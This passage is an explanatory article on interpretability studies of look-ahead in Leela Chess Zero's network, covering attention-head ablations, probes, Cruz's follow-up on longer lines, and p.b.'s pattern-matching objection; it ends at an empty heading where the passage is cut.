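The intervention stops L12H12 from copying information from h4 to g6. It leaves the vector at h4 unchanged. L12H12 still copies from h4 to the other squares, and the other 359 heads can still copy from h4 to g6. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position (360 heads × 4,096 weights), and the intervention changes one of them.

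In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fall by more than 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero has a much smaller effect. So in these puzzles, the head seems to contribute to the decision mostly by copying information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Jenner told Filan that switching off a random other head also has very little effect.

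Some of the damage could come from putting the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, since the softmax never produces an exact zero and the weights for g6 no longer sum to one after the change. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because zeroing all the other 4,095 weights disturbs the head far more but does less damage.

The fall exceeds 1.5 in only a little over a tenth of the puzzles. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described the project's effects in general as large where they occur but not very consistent, and said that some puzzles show none. The group examined some of those puzzles by hand and could often find a reason, but he added that explaining away individual cases perhaps shouldn't convince readers. The paper's narrower claim, that this route is crucial in a substantial fraction of positions, fits the numbers.

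Sandmann and colleagues repeated the ablation on puzzles where the network ranks the right move first in an intermediate layer but ends up choosing a wrong one. In 61.6% of these puzzles, ablating the single weight still had a larger effect than ablating the other 4,095.

### Where the result reverses

Most of the puzzles are sacrifices, in which the first and second moves land on the same square. In the rest, zeroing L12H12's attention weight from the third move's target square to the first's has less effect than zeroing its other 4,095 weights. Jenner and colleagues found no other qualitative difference between the two groups of puzzles.

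The reversal occurs because, compared with the full set of puzzles, the single weight matters less in this group and the other 4,095 matter more. The researchers suggest that L12H12 may serve a different function in these positions. It also seems less important there, since patching the whole head has a much smaller average effect.

When the first two moves share a target square, as they do on g6, the information that L12H12 delivers there could concern either move. In the smaller group, the two moves have separate target squares, so their links can be tested separately. Cutting the link from the third move's target to the second move's target had even less effect than cutting the link to the first move's target. This suggests that the information matters mainly for the first move, but both effects are small in this group, so the result is only weak evidence about sacrifices.

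*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divides the puzzles with three-move lines into finer groups, according to which moves land on the same square. When the first two moves share a target square and the third lands elsewhere, patching L12H12 reduces the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any three-move group. Two heads in layer 11 (L11H10 and L11H13) matter more when all three moves land on the same square. No single head has a strong effect when all three squares differ, or when only the second and third moves share a target. The paper also finds that the route from the third move's target square to the first's matters much more in lines that end in checkmate than in those that don't.

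The running example is therefore close to ideal for showing L12H12's effect, since it begins with a sacrifice and ends in mate on the third move. When the first move is not a sacrifice, the third move's target square still affects the network's choice, though less strongly, and how it does so is unknown. Several heads might carry the information together, in which case patching them one at a time could miss their effect.

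### What the rook would attack from h4

Information about h4 can favor the sacrifice only if the network first connects a rook on h4 with the black king on h8. Jenner and colleagues looked for this step in what they call *piece-movement heads*, attention heads whose weights follow the way a particular piece moves. For example, h4 exchanges information mainly with squares in its row and column in a rook head, and with squares a knight's jump away in a knight head.

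They found these heads by inspecting attention weights in random example positions, and counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads, out of 360 in total, are spread fairly evenly through the layers. Such heads should be easy to learn, because the input already records which squares some piece could reach from each square.

Other pieces fit this pattern less well. The network has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it can combine rook and bishop heads to cover a queen's moves. The researchers left out pawns because pawns capture and advance differently, and different heads seem to handle the two. They also left out kings because few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move.

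Piece-movement heads are useful for the current position, for example to find which pieces are under attack. The hypothesis was that the network also uses them for pieces on squares they have not yet reached. In the running example, h4 is empty, but if the network represents the rook's future arrival there, rook heads could spread that information along the h-column to the king.

To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. For the rook's move from d4 to h4, they set the attention weights from h4 to other squares to zero in all 29 rook heads, except the weight from h4 to d4. Keeping that weight lets the network consider the move itself, so the ablation targets only the move's consequences. By this count, the intervention zeroes 63 weights in each rook head, or 1,827 in total, about 0.1%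 of the network's attention weights.

The paper uses this puzzle to explain the ablation, but the puzzle would not qualify for the experiment because its line ends with mate on the third move. The researchers included only lines longer than three moves, so that there would be something left to work out after the third. An immediate mate might be easy to recognise without working out any later moves. There are at least several thousand of these longer lines.

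In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Two controls did much less damage:

- cutting the information leaving the same square in heads that match other piece types, such as the knight and bishop heads when the third move is a rook move;
- cutting the information leaving a random square.

The damage depends on both the square and the type of piece that will move there, as the hypothesis predicts. If zeroing this many weights damaged the network generally, a random square should have produced similar falls. If h4 held important information that many kinds of heads spread around the board, cutting the knight and bishop heads should also have caused damage. The effect is more widespread than the one for L12H12, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the L12H12 intervention changes a single weight, while this one changes well over a thousand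 and was tested on a different selection of puzzles.

The ablation doesn't show what information the heads carry, or that all of it travels "forward". In the matching heads, it removes every link out of the third move's target except the one to the source square, so it also removes any direct link to the first move's target. In the running example, a rook on h4 doesn't attack g6, so rook heads should carry little between those squares. But in puzzles where the piece would attack the first move's target from there, the ablation could also be cutting a direct route to the present move.

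### Reading the third move from the activations

These interventions show that the network relies on information from the third move's target square, but not that this information identifies the third move. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activations. The probe has the same structure that an attention head uses to choose where to copy from.

Write $t_1$ and $t_3$ for the target squares of the first and third moves, and $h_i$ for the residual-stream vector of square $i$. The query and key part of L12H12's score for copying from $t_3$ to $t_1$ is, up to scaling,

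$$(W_Q\,h_{t_1})\cdot(W_K\,h_{t_3}),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the network learned in training. Since this score is often high for the right pair of squares, the researchers could have used it directly to predict the third move. But the network did not learn those matrices for that purpose, so they trained new ones of the same shape. The probe works in two steps.

1. Given the first move's target square, it assigns a probability to each square $y$ of being the third move's target:

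$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big((\tilde Q\,h_{t_1})\cdot(\tilde K\,h_y)+b\big).$$

2. Given the third move's target square, it assigns a probability to each square of being the third move's source square $s_3$, using a separate set of matrices:

$$\Pr(s_3=y\mid t_3)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big((\tilde Q'\,h_{t_3})\cdot(\tilde K'\,h_y)+b'\big).$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are learned constants. The probe is *bilinear*, meaning its score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. In the running example, the first step starts from g6, which comes from the network's choice of move, and should pick out h4. The second step starts from h4 and should pick out d4, which completes the rook move. In training, the second step receives the true target square, but in testing it receives the square the first step predicted, so an error in the first step carries over.

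The researchers trained a separate probe on the activations after each layer, using 70% of the puzzles, and tested it on the other 30%. Each matrix has 32 rows and 768 columns, like the query and key matrices of a head in Leela's network, so each step has only about 49,000 weights to learn. Other sizes worked about as well.

The probe's accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The paper gives this figure in one place for predicting the third move and in another for predicting only its target square. If it refers to the target square, accuracy for the complete move can't be higher, because the probe must also get the source square right. Sandmann and colleagues trained the same kind of probe again and reached 90% on solved puzzles.

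A probe might learn some chess of its own, for instance that third moves tend to land near the enemy king. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. It reached 15 ± 2% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for guessing one of the 64 squares at random, probably because the activations of a random network still contain information about where the pieces stand. The probe reached 92% on the trained network, which shows that training produced activations from which a simple probe can easily read the third move.

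An accuracy of 92% is only possible because the puzzle filter favours forced lines. If the opponent had two equally likely replies that required different third moves, even a probe with perfect access to the network's representations could predict the right one only half the time. The 92% therefore applies to forced lines that the network solves, and isn't an estimate of how often the network represents its next move in an ordinary game.

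### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use to choose its move. For example, the input attaches the players' castling rights to all 64 squares, so a probe could probably recover them from almost any square in the early layers, even when they don't affect the best move. Similarly, a probe that accurately predicts the rook move doesn't show that the network chose the knight move because of the rook move.

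Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, and that he would worry about any claim about mechanism that relied only on it. The interventions show cause and effect, but they are less obviously about future moves than the probe result is.

Filan asked about an experiment that would combine the two kinds of evidence by removing from the activations whatever the probe uses to recognise the future move. Jenner said that subtracting this component often damages the network's play, but that other, random changes to the activations have similarly large effects, so the damage can't be attributed to the loss of the future move. A more convincing experiment would add a component taken from the probe and make the network choose a specific different move that fits a different continuation. Jenner said the group had no such results.

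The timing loosely connects the probe with L12H12. The probe is most accurate after layer 12, where L12H12 acts, and from that layer on the first move's target is the most important square for patching. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* finds that probe accuracy for future moves drops sharply at the last layer, and suggests that the output heads rely on information about the immediate move and no longer need the rest of the line.

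### The same interventions and the network's forecast

Jenner and colleagues found that ablating the single weight in L12H12 or the piece-movement heads also lowered the value head's log odds of a win, in broadly the same pattern as for the correct move. The probe has no value-head version because it takes its input from the shared layers and uses neither the policy output nor the value output.

The two output heads share most of the network, so some agreement is unsurprising. But the policy head scores a move from two squares, while the value head uses the whole board. The value head compresses each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins these into a list of 2,048 and passes it through a small network. It could in principle get information about the mate directly from h4. Yet its forecast still gets worse when the researchers cut the link to the first move's target, which suggests that the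 forecast also uses the information L12H12 moves there.

The only new finding is that L14H3, a head in the last layer, seems very important to the value head's forecast. Its average effect is so large that L12H12's looks minor beside it in the chart, but L12H12 matters as much to the forecast as to the choice of move, with a reduction of 0.49. Because L14H3 is in the last layer, the information it moves gets almost no further processing before the output. It may gather information for the forecast, but the researchers don't investigate its function.

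### What is missing from the mechanism

L12H12 can copy information from h4 to g6 only if it gives that pair of squares a high attention weight, which it computes from the output of earlier layers. By the end of layer 11, the vectors for the two squares must therefore mark them in some way as part of the same combination. Tracing how the earlier layers do this would show whether the network steps through the moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not trace it.

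The researchers expect smolgen, the module that adjusts attention weights using the whole board, to make it much harder to explain how the network arrives at those weights. The probe succeeds without any equivalent of smolgen, which shows that query and key vectors alone can locate the third move's target.

It is also unclear how the two kinds of heads work together. If rook heads carry information from h4 to the king's square, the result must then get from there to g6. It might return to h4 before L12H12 acts, or take a route that avoids h4. Both would be consistent with the ablation results, and the published experiments don't trace information along the whole path.

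Jenner and colleagues expect that many heads that don't specialise in one piece type also contribute to look-ahead, and that heads other than L12H12 may carry information back to the present move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later identified two candidates, L12H17 and L13H3, mainly in lines longer than three moves. It is still unknown what information any of these heads carry. L12H12 might copy a specific rook move to h4 into g6, or only a signal that something good follows the sacrifice. Cutting the link would lower the log odds of the sacrifice in either case.

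## How many moves ahead does the effect reach, and does the network compare lines?

The 2024 experiments focus on the third move and follow a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues list the single line among the main limitations of their work, because they did not test whether Leela's network compares lines, which would turn look-ahead into search. Diogo Cruz studied both how far ahead the network looks and whether it compares lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which appeared in 2025 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

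Cruz concludes that the network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several sequences of moves. The count of seven includes the move the network is choosing, so the seventh move comes six plies later and is the player's fourth turn. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than the evidence for the third and fifth. The experiment on multiple sequences suggests that the network represents two lines in the same forward pass, but it doesn't show that the network compares them.

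Cruz used the same network and methods (patching, ablation and probing) as the 2024 paper. For the third and fifth moves, Cruz reused the original set of roughly 22,000 puzzles, some of which have lines of five moves or more. For the seventh move, Cruz searched the full Lichess collection of about four million puzzles and found about 2,200 usable ones with a principal variation of exactly seven moves. The comparison of lines uses about 600 puzzles.

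Seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filter for them. The weak network could give the right first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela's network still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but the filter didn't check its choices from the fourth move on. In some of these puzzles, Leela would probably play a different continuation from the one in the database. The database's seventh move would then look less important than the seventh move of the line Leela would play.

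### Grouping puzzles by where the moves land

The 2024 paper split its puzzles into two groups, according to whether the first two moves land on the same square. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, giving moves that land on the same square the same digit. In the running example, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it on g6 and the rook goes to h4, so the label is 112. Three different squares would give 123. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent's reply goes to a new square and the player captures there.

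A longer line has a longer string. Suppose the rook's check on h4 were not mate, Black could take the rook, and White's queen then gave mate on h5. The target squares would be g6, g6, h4, h4 and h5, which gives 11223, a line with two sacrifices in a row.

The strings also show which moves an experiment can tell apart. If the fifth move lands on the same square as the first, patching that square disturbs information about both moves, so Cruz generally leaves such groups out when comparing the size of effects. Three-move groups such as 112 now contain only puzzles that end at the third move, whereas the 2024 groups also included longer lines that began the same way.

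### From the third move to the seventh

How much a later move's target square matters depends largely on how it relates to the squares of the two moves before it. Cruz describes any three consecutive moves (the player's, the opponent's, the player's) with letters. In AAC, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves somewhere else. In ABC, all three moves land on different squares. In ACC, the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. Patching the last of the three squares usually has the strongest effect in AAC and the weakest in ACC:

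| Last three moves | Third move | Fifth move | Seventh move | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 112 | 12334 | 1123445 | Strongest |
| ABC | 123 | 12345 | 1123456 | Weaker, but about equal to AAC at the seventh move |
| ACC | 122 | 12344 | 1123455 | Weakest |

The order holds for the third move in three-move lines and the fifth move in five-move lines. For the seventh move it holds only in part, and only among lines whose first four moves share a pattern. It is also less reliable for moves in the middle of a line. For example, the third move's square has about the same effect in 11223, 12334 and 12223, although their first three moves follow different patterns (AAC, ABC and ACC).

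Cruz plots the sizes of these effects as curves with 50% and 90% intervals. The intervals matter because the effect of the fifth move's square varies considerably between puzzles, even within a group. Each group in this part of the study has at least 50 puzzles, which is enough to estimate an average, but the fifth move may still have no visible effect in many individual puzzles.

One possible reason for the order is that in AAC the player sacrifices a piece on A and the move to C justifies the sacrifice, so without information about C the network would have little basis for playing it. A capture at the end of an ACC sequence often just wins back material, and the first move may have other merits. The result for ACC is still a little surprising. Two moves land on C, so if the network stored information about both of them there, patching C should do more damage, not less. This fits the earlier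 finding that the opponent's replies leave little direct trace in the patching results.

The effect nearly disappears at the seventh move. In the group 1123456, patching that move's target square reduces the log odds by an amount Cruz calls non-negligible but relatively small, and probably at the limit of what the network can do. The effect is also small in the other seven-move groups, and its importance varies.

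The probes lead to much the same conclusion. For 12345 lines, probes recover the target squares of all five moves with high accuracy, though accuracy falls for later moves. Accuracy is usually highest at layer 13. For the seventh move in 1123456 lines, the probe does only slightly better on Leela's network than on a control network with random weights. Probes on the control are noticeably more accurate for the first and second moves than for later ones, so each move needs its own comparison.

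The probe predicts the opponent's fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth, which breaks the trend. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The filter could also explain the difference, because it selects for a forced second move but, as Cruz describes it, does not require the fourth to be forced. If Black has two reasonable defences at the fourth move and White meets both with the same fifth move, the fifth is easier to predict for any method and any network.

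The claim that the network looks "up to seven moves ahead" rests on a small patching effect and a probe that does only slightly better than its control, in a set of puzzles selected less strictly than the rest. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger. It comes from patching, probing and ablation, though the results are much less consistent than for the third move.

### One head at several distances

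L12H12, the head that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first's, also carries information from later moves. Using zero ablation, Cruz found that in 11223 lines it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square and to the third's. In the queen example, these links run from h5 to g6 and from h5 to h4. In 11234 lines, the head also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's, but less. In a few seven-move groups, the link from the seventh move to the first has a small effect.

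The head seems to respond to the same patterns that determine the patching results, wherever they occur in the line. It is most active for AAC, less so for ABC, and does not copy directly from the last square of an ACC sequence. When a line contains AAC twice, as 11223 does at moves 1-2-3 and 3-4-5, the later occurrence usually takes precedence, and the link from the third move to the first is weaker than in other lines that start with a sacrifice.

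Cruz takes this as a sign that one mechanism handles moves 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and 5-6-7, and that the network has learned something more general than a separate rule for each distance. The paper lists exceptions to this pattern. In 12334 lines, L12H12 copies mainly from the third move to the first, although the pattern predicts a copy from the fifth. In 12344 lines it appears to do something else, and in the seven-move groups 1112345 and 1234567 it moves information between squares that Cruz could not identify.

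The evidence for "the same mechanism" is that the same head links squares that stand in the same relation to each other. It doesn't show that the network works through moves 3-4-5 in the way it works through moves 1-2-3. A player calculating backwards might start from the mate on h5, conclude that the rook sacrifice on h4 works, and conclude from that that the knight sacrifice on g6 works. To do the same, the network would have to pass information from the fifth move's square to the third's, and then to the first's. L12H12 cannot carry out both steps, because a head acts only once in each forward pass. After it moves information to h4 in layer 12, a head in layer 13 or 14 would have to move it to g6.

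L13H3 could be that second head. In five-move lines that open with a sacrifice, it carries some information from the third move's square to the first move's square if the third and fourth moves share a square (as in 11223) or the fourth and fifth do (as in 11233). But Cruz tested the heads separately, which can't distinguish a relay from two independent routes. And the direct link from the fifth move to the first skips the intermediate step.

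Another head in layer 12, L12H17, has no significant role in three-move puzzles. In longer puzzles that open with a sacrifice, it carries information almost exclusively from the third move's square to the first move's. It matters most when the fifth move returns to the first move's square, and in those lines the network relies on it more than on L12H12. L12H12 has a larger role in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't.

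Cruz's description of L12H17 doesn't fit every group. It says the head serves lines that open with a sacrifice and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares, but Cruz also lists 11222 and 12223 among the groups that respond strongly to it. The fourth and fifth moves of 11222 land on the same square, and 12223 does not open with a sacrifice. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are even less clear. Patching them has an effect in lines such as 11111 and 11112, but cutting their links between the squares of the line does very little, so they probably contribute in some other way.

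The split between mates and other lines may mean that the network has learned to recognise typical mating combinations, because a network that worked out where a line leads and then judged the result wouldn't obviously need a different head for mates. But a mate ends the game and a gain of material only improves a player's position, so even a network that looks ahead might handle them separately. Cruz accepts that the study cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. That limitation is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the work challenges the view of neural networks as "merely statistical pattern matchers". Cruz also notes that the methods may miss effects spread over several components, and that chess may not represent other planning tasks.

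### Two candidate moves with equal chances

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it has no clear preference between two first moves, each beginning a different line, A or B. Squares 1A and 3A are the target squares of the first and third moves in line A, and 1B and 3B are the corresponding squares in line B. Cruz patched one of these four squares at a time and measured the change in the log odds of both first moves.

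The conditions were strict:

- Leela's network had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%, with about 50% each as the ideal.
- After either first move, it had to give one reply at least 70%, and after that reply one third move at least 70%.
- One of the two lines had to be the principal variation, with exactly three moves and no checkmate.
- The four squares 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B had to be different from one another, and the opponent's replies could not land on the third moves' squares.
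- The puzzle still had to be hard for the weak network.
- In the corrupted position, both first moves had to remain legal but become much less attractive.

About 600 of the 4,062,423 puzzles met these conditions. Cruz excluded mates because the network behaves differently when a quick mate is available, even if it isn't the most likely move. The final condition prevents a corruption from spoiling only one of the lines, which would bias the comparison.

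Patching 1B consistently raises the odds of the first move of line A, and patching 1A raises the odds of the first move of line B. This is unsurprising, because the policy head computes the first move's logit partly from its target square. More interestingly, patching 3B often raises the odds of the first move of line A, and patching 3A often does the same for line B. Damaging the information about one line's third move therefore often makes the network more likely to choose the other line.

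The effects are smaller than in the single-line experiments, and Cruz notes that in half to two-thirds of the puzzles the two first moves don't have equal probabilities after all. The charts cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, two of which fall below the minimum of 50 that Cruz uses elsewhere. The main text shows the group of 71, whose string is 123425. The first three digits describe line A and the last three describe line B, and the 2 in the middle of each means that the opponent replies on the same square in both lines.

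The small samples are less of a problem than the measure. A softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one, so anything that lowers one move's logit raises the odds of every other move, whether or not the network has compared them. Let $p_B$ be the probability of line B's first move and $r$ the combined probability of all moves other than the two candidates. If patching lowers the logit of B's first move by $d$ and changes no other logit, the log odds of A's first move rise by

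$$\log\frac{p_B+r}{p_B\,e^{-d}+r}.$$

Suppose the first moves of lines A and B each start at 45%, with 10% for all other moves, and patching 3B lowers the logit of B's first move by 1. B's first move then drops to 23% and A's rises to 63%, a gain of about 0.73 in log odds, although the network's assessment of line A hasn't changed.

So the result has a simple explanation that involves no comparison of lines. The third move of each line supports that line's first move, as in the earlier experiments, and the two first moves compete at the output because the move probabilities must sum to one. On this explanation, the network recognises or works out two promising continuations in parallel and scores each one. This still adds to the 2024 results, which followed only one line per puzzle, but it falls short of search, which would require the network to use information about one line when assessing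 the other.

The behaviour of L12H12 supports this more modest interpretation. In the two-line puzzles, it moves information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, but no significant amount between the lines, and Cruz describes the two as "processed independently". Another head could still compare the lines, as could the feed-forward networks once information about both lines has reached the same square, but nobody has found a comparison in either place.

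The choice of puzzles also makes it harder to detect any comparison between lines. Only one move in a Lichess puzzle preserves the player's advantage, so one of the two candidates is always a mistake, even if the network rates them about equally. In these positions, the network either didn't compare the lines or compared them without clearly favoring one. If it does sometimes search, it would be better to look at positions where a second line is tempting but the network rates it much lower.

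### Positions with two mates

The separation between the lines breaks down in positions where two different sacrifices both force mate on the third move. Cruz found no such puzzles among the four million on Lichess, so he constructed some by hand. Cruz suggests that these positions may be so unusual that they never appeared in the network's training. But their absence from Lichess isn't evidence of that, because Lichess doesn't accept positions with two winning moves as puzzles.

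In one of the constructed positions, the network chose neither mate. L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. Cruz then altered the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive. The network now preferred the mating moves, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly. The head linked the third move of each line to the first move of the same line, but it also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other.

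Cruz takes these crossed links as a sign that the network is evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way, but they could equally mean that it is mixing the lines up. One sacrifice leading to mate is no reason to play the other, and an attention head that connects any square where mate is possible with any square where a sacrifice is possible would produce the same links.

Lines can also branch later. Cruz found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. In the clearest example, both mating squares supported the choice of the first move, although L12H12 contributed relatively little. The network does not need to choose between the branches here, since either one justifies the sacrifice.

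The two-line experiment would be stronger evidence if it measured the log of the ratio between two moves' probabilities. This equals the difference between their logits, so it doesn't depend on the other moves. If patching 3B raised the probability of A's first move relative to that of a move in neither line, the softmax could not explain the increase. The network would then be scoring line A higher because line B had become worse.

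## Could recognition of multi-move patterns explain the same results?

The experiments show that Leela's network uses information about squares that matter only later in a line. In comments under Jenner's post on the forum LessWrong, p.b. argued that a network that only recognises multi-move patterns would use the same information. It would need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so scrambling the activations on that square would make it less likely to choose the knight sacrifice, even if it did not work through the moves.

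p.b. took the argument a step further. The network usually solves these puzzles, so the information needed to solve them must reach its output, and finding that information along the way doesn't show how the network produced it. A network that looks ahead would produce it by a general procedure that predicts moves, follows them and assesses the resulting positions. A network that recognises multi-move patterns would rely on a long list of conditions, learned separately for each type of combination. p.b. concluded that Jenner's methods could not tell the two apart even in principle.

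A network that recognises patterns and one that looks ahead would behave differently in positions unlike any they had trained on. Suppose a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the rook's mate, but no training position contained such a block. p.b. accepted that the network probably has general circuits for working out where a bishop can go. But a pattern recogniser would have no reason to connect the bishop's move to the knight sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would examine the position after the rook's check and find the block.

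### Which findings fit the objection

The patching result fits the objection well, though not as completely as p.b. suggests. To solve the running example, the network must move information about a possible blocker on h6 to g6 or to the knight's starting square, but that information doesn't have to pass through h4. A network that stored the combination as a list of conditions could check each one directly from g6, and patching h4 would then do little harm. The large effect on h4 suggests that the network first computes something about that square and then passes it on. But a pattern recogniser could easily do this too. Whether a rook can safely give check from h4 matters in many combinations, so it would be efficient to compute that once, on h4, and reuse the result.

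Jenner told Filan that the group could think of no explanation for such large effects except that the network considers future moves, though it is hard to be sure there isn't one. He thought it unlikely that the third move's target squares just happen to be important for heuristic reasons, because patching them does more damage on average than patching the most important of the other squares. This is a good argument against a rule that values h4 because it is in the king's column, but not against a multi-move pattern in which h4 matters because the rook can go there.

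The single attention weight in L12H12 is harder to explain as pattern recognition. A pattern recogniser would also need some head to carry information from h4 to g6, but if it had learned each combination separately, so many of them would have no obvious reason to use the same head. In his replies to p.b., Jenner relied mainly on the attention heads because they seem to do the same job across a broad range of positions. He thought the probe supported the same conclusion less clearly.

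It is unclear how general L12H12 is. It matters most for sacrifices and for lines that end in mate, which is the kind of specialisation p.b. would expect. According to *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, the pattern account implies that this head would carry information between the squares of future and present moves only when the position matches a learned pattern. Testing this would require positions in which the combination works but is unlike anything in training.

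The results for the piece-movement heads are the hardest to explain by pattern recognition. When Jenner and colleagues cut the information leaving the third move's target square, they kept the link back to the square the piece comes from, so in the running example the network still had the information that the rook can reach h4. If the pattern were only "this sacrifice works when a rook can reach the h-column", the cut should have had little effect. Yet in most of the puzzles they tested, it sharply lowered the score of the correct move. The pattern would therefore have to include what the rook would attack from h4, and the network would have to compute this in rook heads even though no rook is there yet.

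p.b. could answer that the network works out what each kind of piece would attack from every square, whether or not a piece will ever move there, and that patterns simply draw on the results. This is possible, but it makes the patterns much more general than the list of conditions p.b. first described.

The experiment also has a weakness unrelated to patterns. When the third move is a capture, an enemy piece is already on its target square. Rook heads may then carry information from that square to other rooks that attack or defend it, and blocking that information could disrupt an ordinary count of attackers and defenders. Neither control rules this out, since one uses heads for the wrong kind of piece and the other uses a random square. Repeating the ablation only where the third move goes to an empty square would rule it out.

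The probe's results are consistent with both look-ahead and pattern recognition. If the network has learned that the knight goes to g6 and then the rook goes to h4, its activations could identify the rook move without calculation. But the probe is so small that the network must store the third move in a fairly uniform way across thousands of puzzles, which again suggests something broader than separate rules. The probe's 92% accuracy doesn't show that the network uses this format for unfamiliar combinations, because the training and test puzzles come from the same filtered collection. Training a probe on puzzles without rook mates, then testing it on rook mates, would be more informative.

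Jenner also told Filan about an informal, unpublished test on a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. The network still forecast a win when the group intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, its forecast fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to a logical "or". A network that worked out both mates would behave this way, but so would one that had learned both combinations as patterns and forecast a win whenever it recognised either.

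### Does the corrupted position make h4 important?

Another possible explanation for the patching results is that the corruption itself makes h4 important. The corruptions tend to spoil something later in the line. For example, the piece on h6 stops a rook on h4 from attacking the king.

Suppose a network recorded only local facts about each square, such as which pieces attack it and which squares a rook there would attack. Its vector for h4 would differ between the clean and corrupted positions even if it never considered the rook's move. If it used those facts to score the sacrifice, patching h4 would lower the score. A large effect on h4 is therefore unsurprising under either account when the corruption changes something about h4 itself. The effect isn't guaranteed, though, because the network could have used information stored on h6 or the king's square instead.

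Corruptions that break the line elsewhere would be a better test. Suppose the change moves the white piece that covers g8, so that the king can escape there after the rook's check. The rook can still reach h4 and give check from it, so the local facts about h4 stay the same, but the check is no longer mate. If patching h4 still lowered the score of the sacrifice, the vector for h4 would have to contain something about the outcome of the rook's move, which would be difficult to explain with local facts alone. Jenner and colleagues could look for this in their existing data by sorting the puzzles by how the corruption spoils the line, but they don't report such a breakdown.

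This concern applies only to patching, because the probe and the experiments that set attention weights to zero use the original puzzles without any corrupted position.

### p.b.'s experiment with composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which tests the network's forecasts instead of its internal state. The idea is that if the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value head should also give a high chance of winning. If it chooses the move because the move resembles others that often work, the value head might give only a moderate or even low chance.

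p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent such positions, usually to be hard to guess, and they tend to look unlike positions from real games. p.b. expected this to expose a network that generalises poorly.

Many of the problems were unsuitable because they used invented rules or had solutions that Stockfish did not confirm. Removing these left 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins. In many of them, White is so far ahead that almost any sensible move wins, and the challenge is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, about 1% of the original collection. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

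The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. p.b. was impressed by this, but argued that three other results made calculation an unlikely explanation.

The first concerned the length of the mate. People and search engines find long mates harder than short ones because they have more positions to examine and more chances to overlook a defence. The network instead solved longer mates more often overall. p.b. suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to include a clever idea.

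The second reason for doubt was the network's forecast of its chance of winning. The forecast was around 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% on those it failed to solve. A player who finds a forced mate becomes almost certain of winning, even if the position looked bad a moment before. p.b. saw no sign of this "Aha!" effect in the network.

Finally, the forecasts depended heavily on material, the total value of each side's pieces. When White was too far behind in material, the average forecast dropped to zero, even in problems where the network had chosen the only winning move. Calculation is useful in such positions because a forced mate wins regardless of material.

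### What the forecasts can show

A rough calculation shows how much the forecasts limit the role of calculation. Suppose the network finds the mate in a fraction $s$ of the problems it solves and then forecasts a win with probability $f$. In the rest, suppose it guesses the first move and forecasts a 30% chance, as in the problems it fails. The average forecast on solved mates would then be

$$s f+(1-s)\times0.30=0.40.$$

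$s$ is about 14% if finding the mate makes the network certain of winning ($f=1$), and 20% if it raises the forecast only to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, since the solved problems may simply have been better positions for White. p.b. also raised this possibility and thought differences between the two sets of problems probably explained the gap.

On these assumptions, the network finds the mate in only a small share of the problems it solves. But the assumptions describe a network that calculates as a person does, reaching a conclusion that overrides everything else. Look-ahead could instead be one of many influences on the network's forecast, raising it somewhat but not to a confident prediction of a win.

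The value head is still a reasonable place to look, because the published version of Jenner and colleagues' paper claims look-ahead in both the policy and value networks. However, Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head usually favors the correct move in puzzles where the policy head picks it at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Because the two heads can disagree, the value head's forecast is an imperfect guide to why the network chose a move.

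The results on mate length are hard to interpret. Chess composers count only the winning side's moves, so a mate in $n$ takes $2n-1$ plies, and the running example, a mate in two, takes three. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found only a weak effect for the seventh ply, which would deliver mate in four. Mates in five to nine are beyond any look-ahead that the internal experiments have detected, so the network must solve them mainly by other means. Look-ahead should still help with mates in two or three, but if those problems also have the least natural first moves, the two effects could cancel out. Comparing short and long mates whose first moves look equally natural would separate the two effects.

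### Jenner's replies

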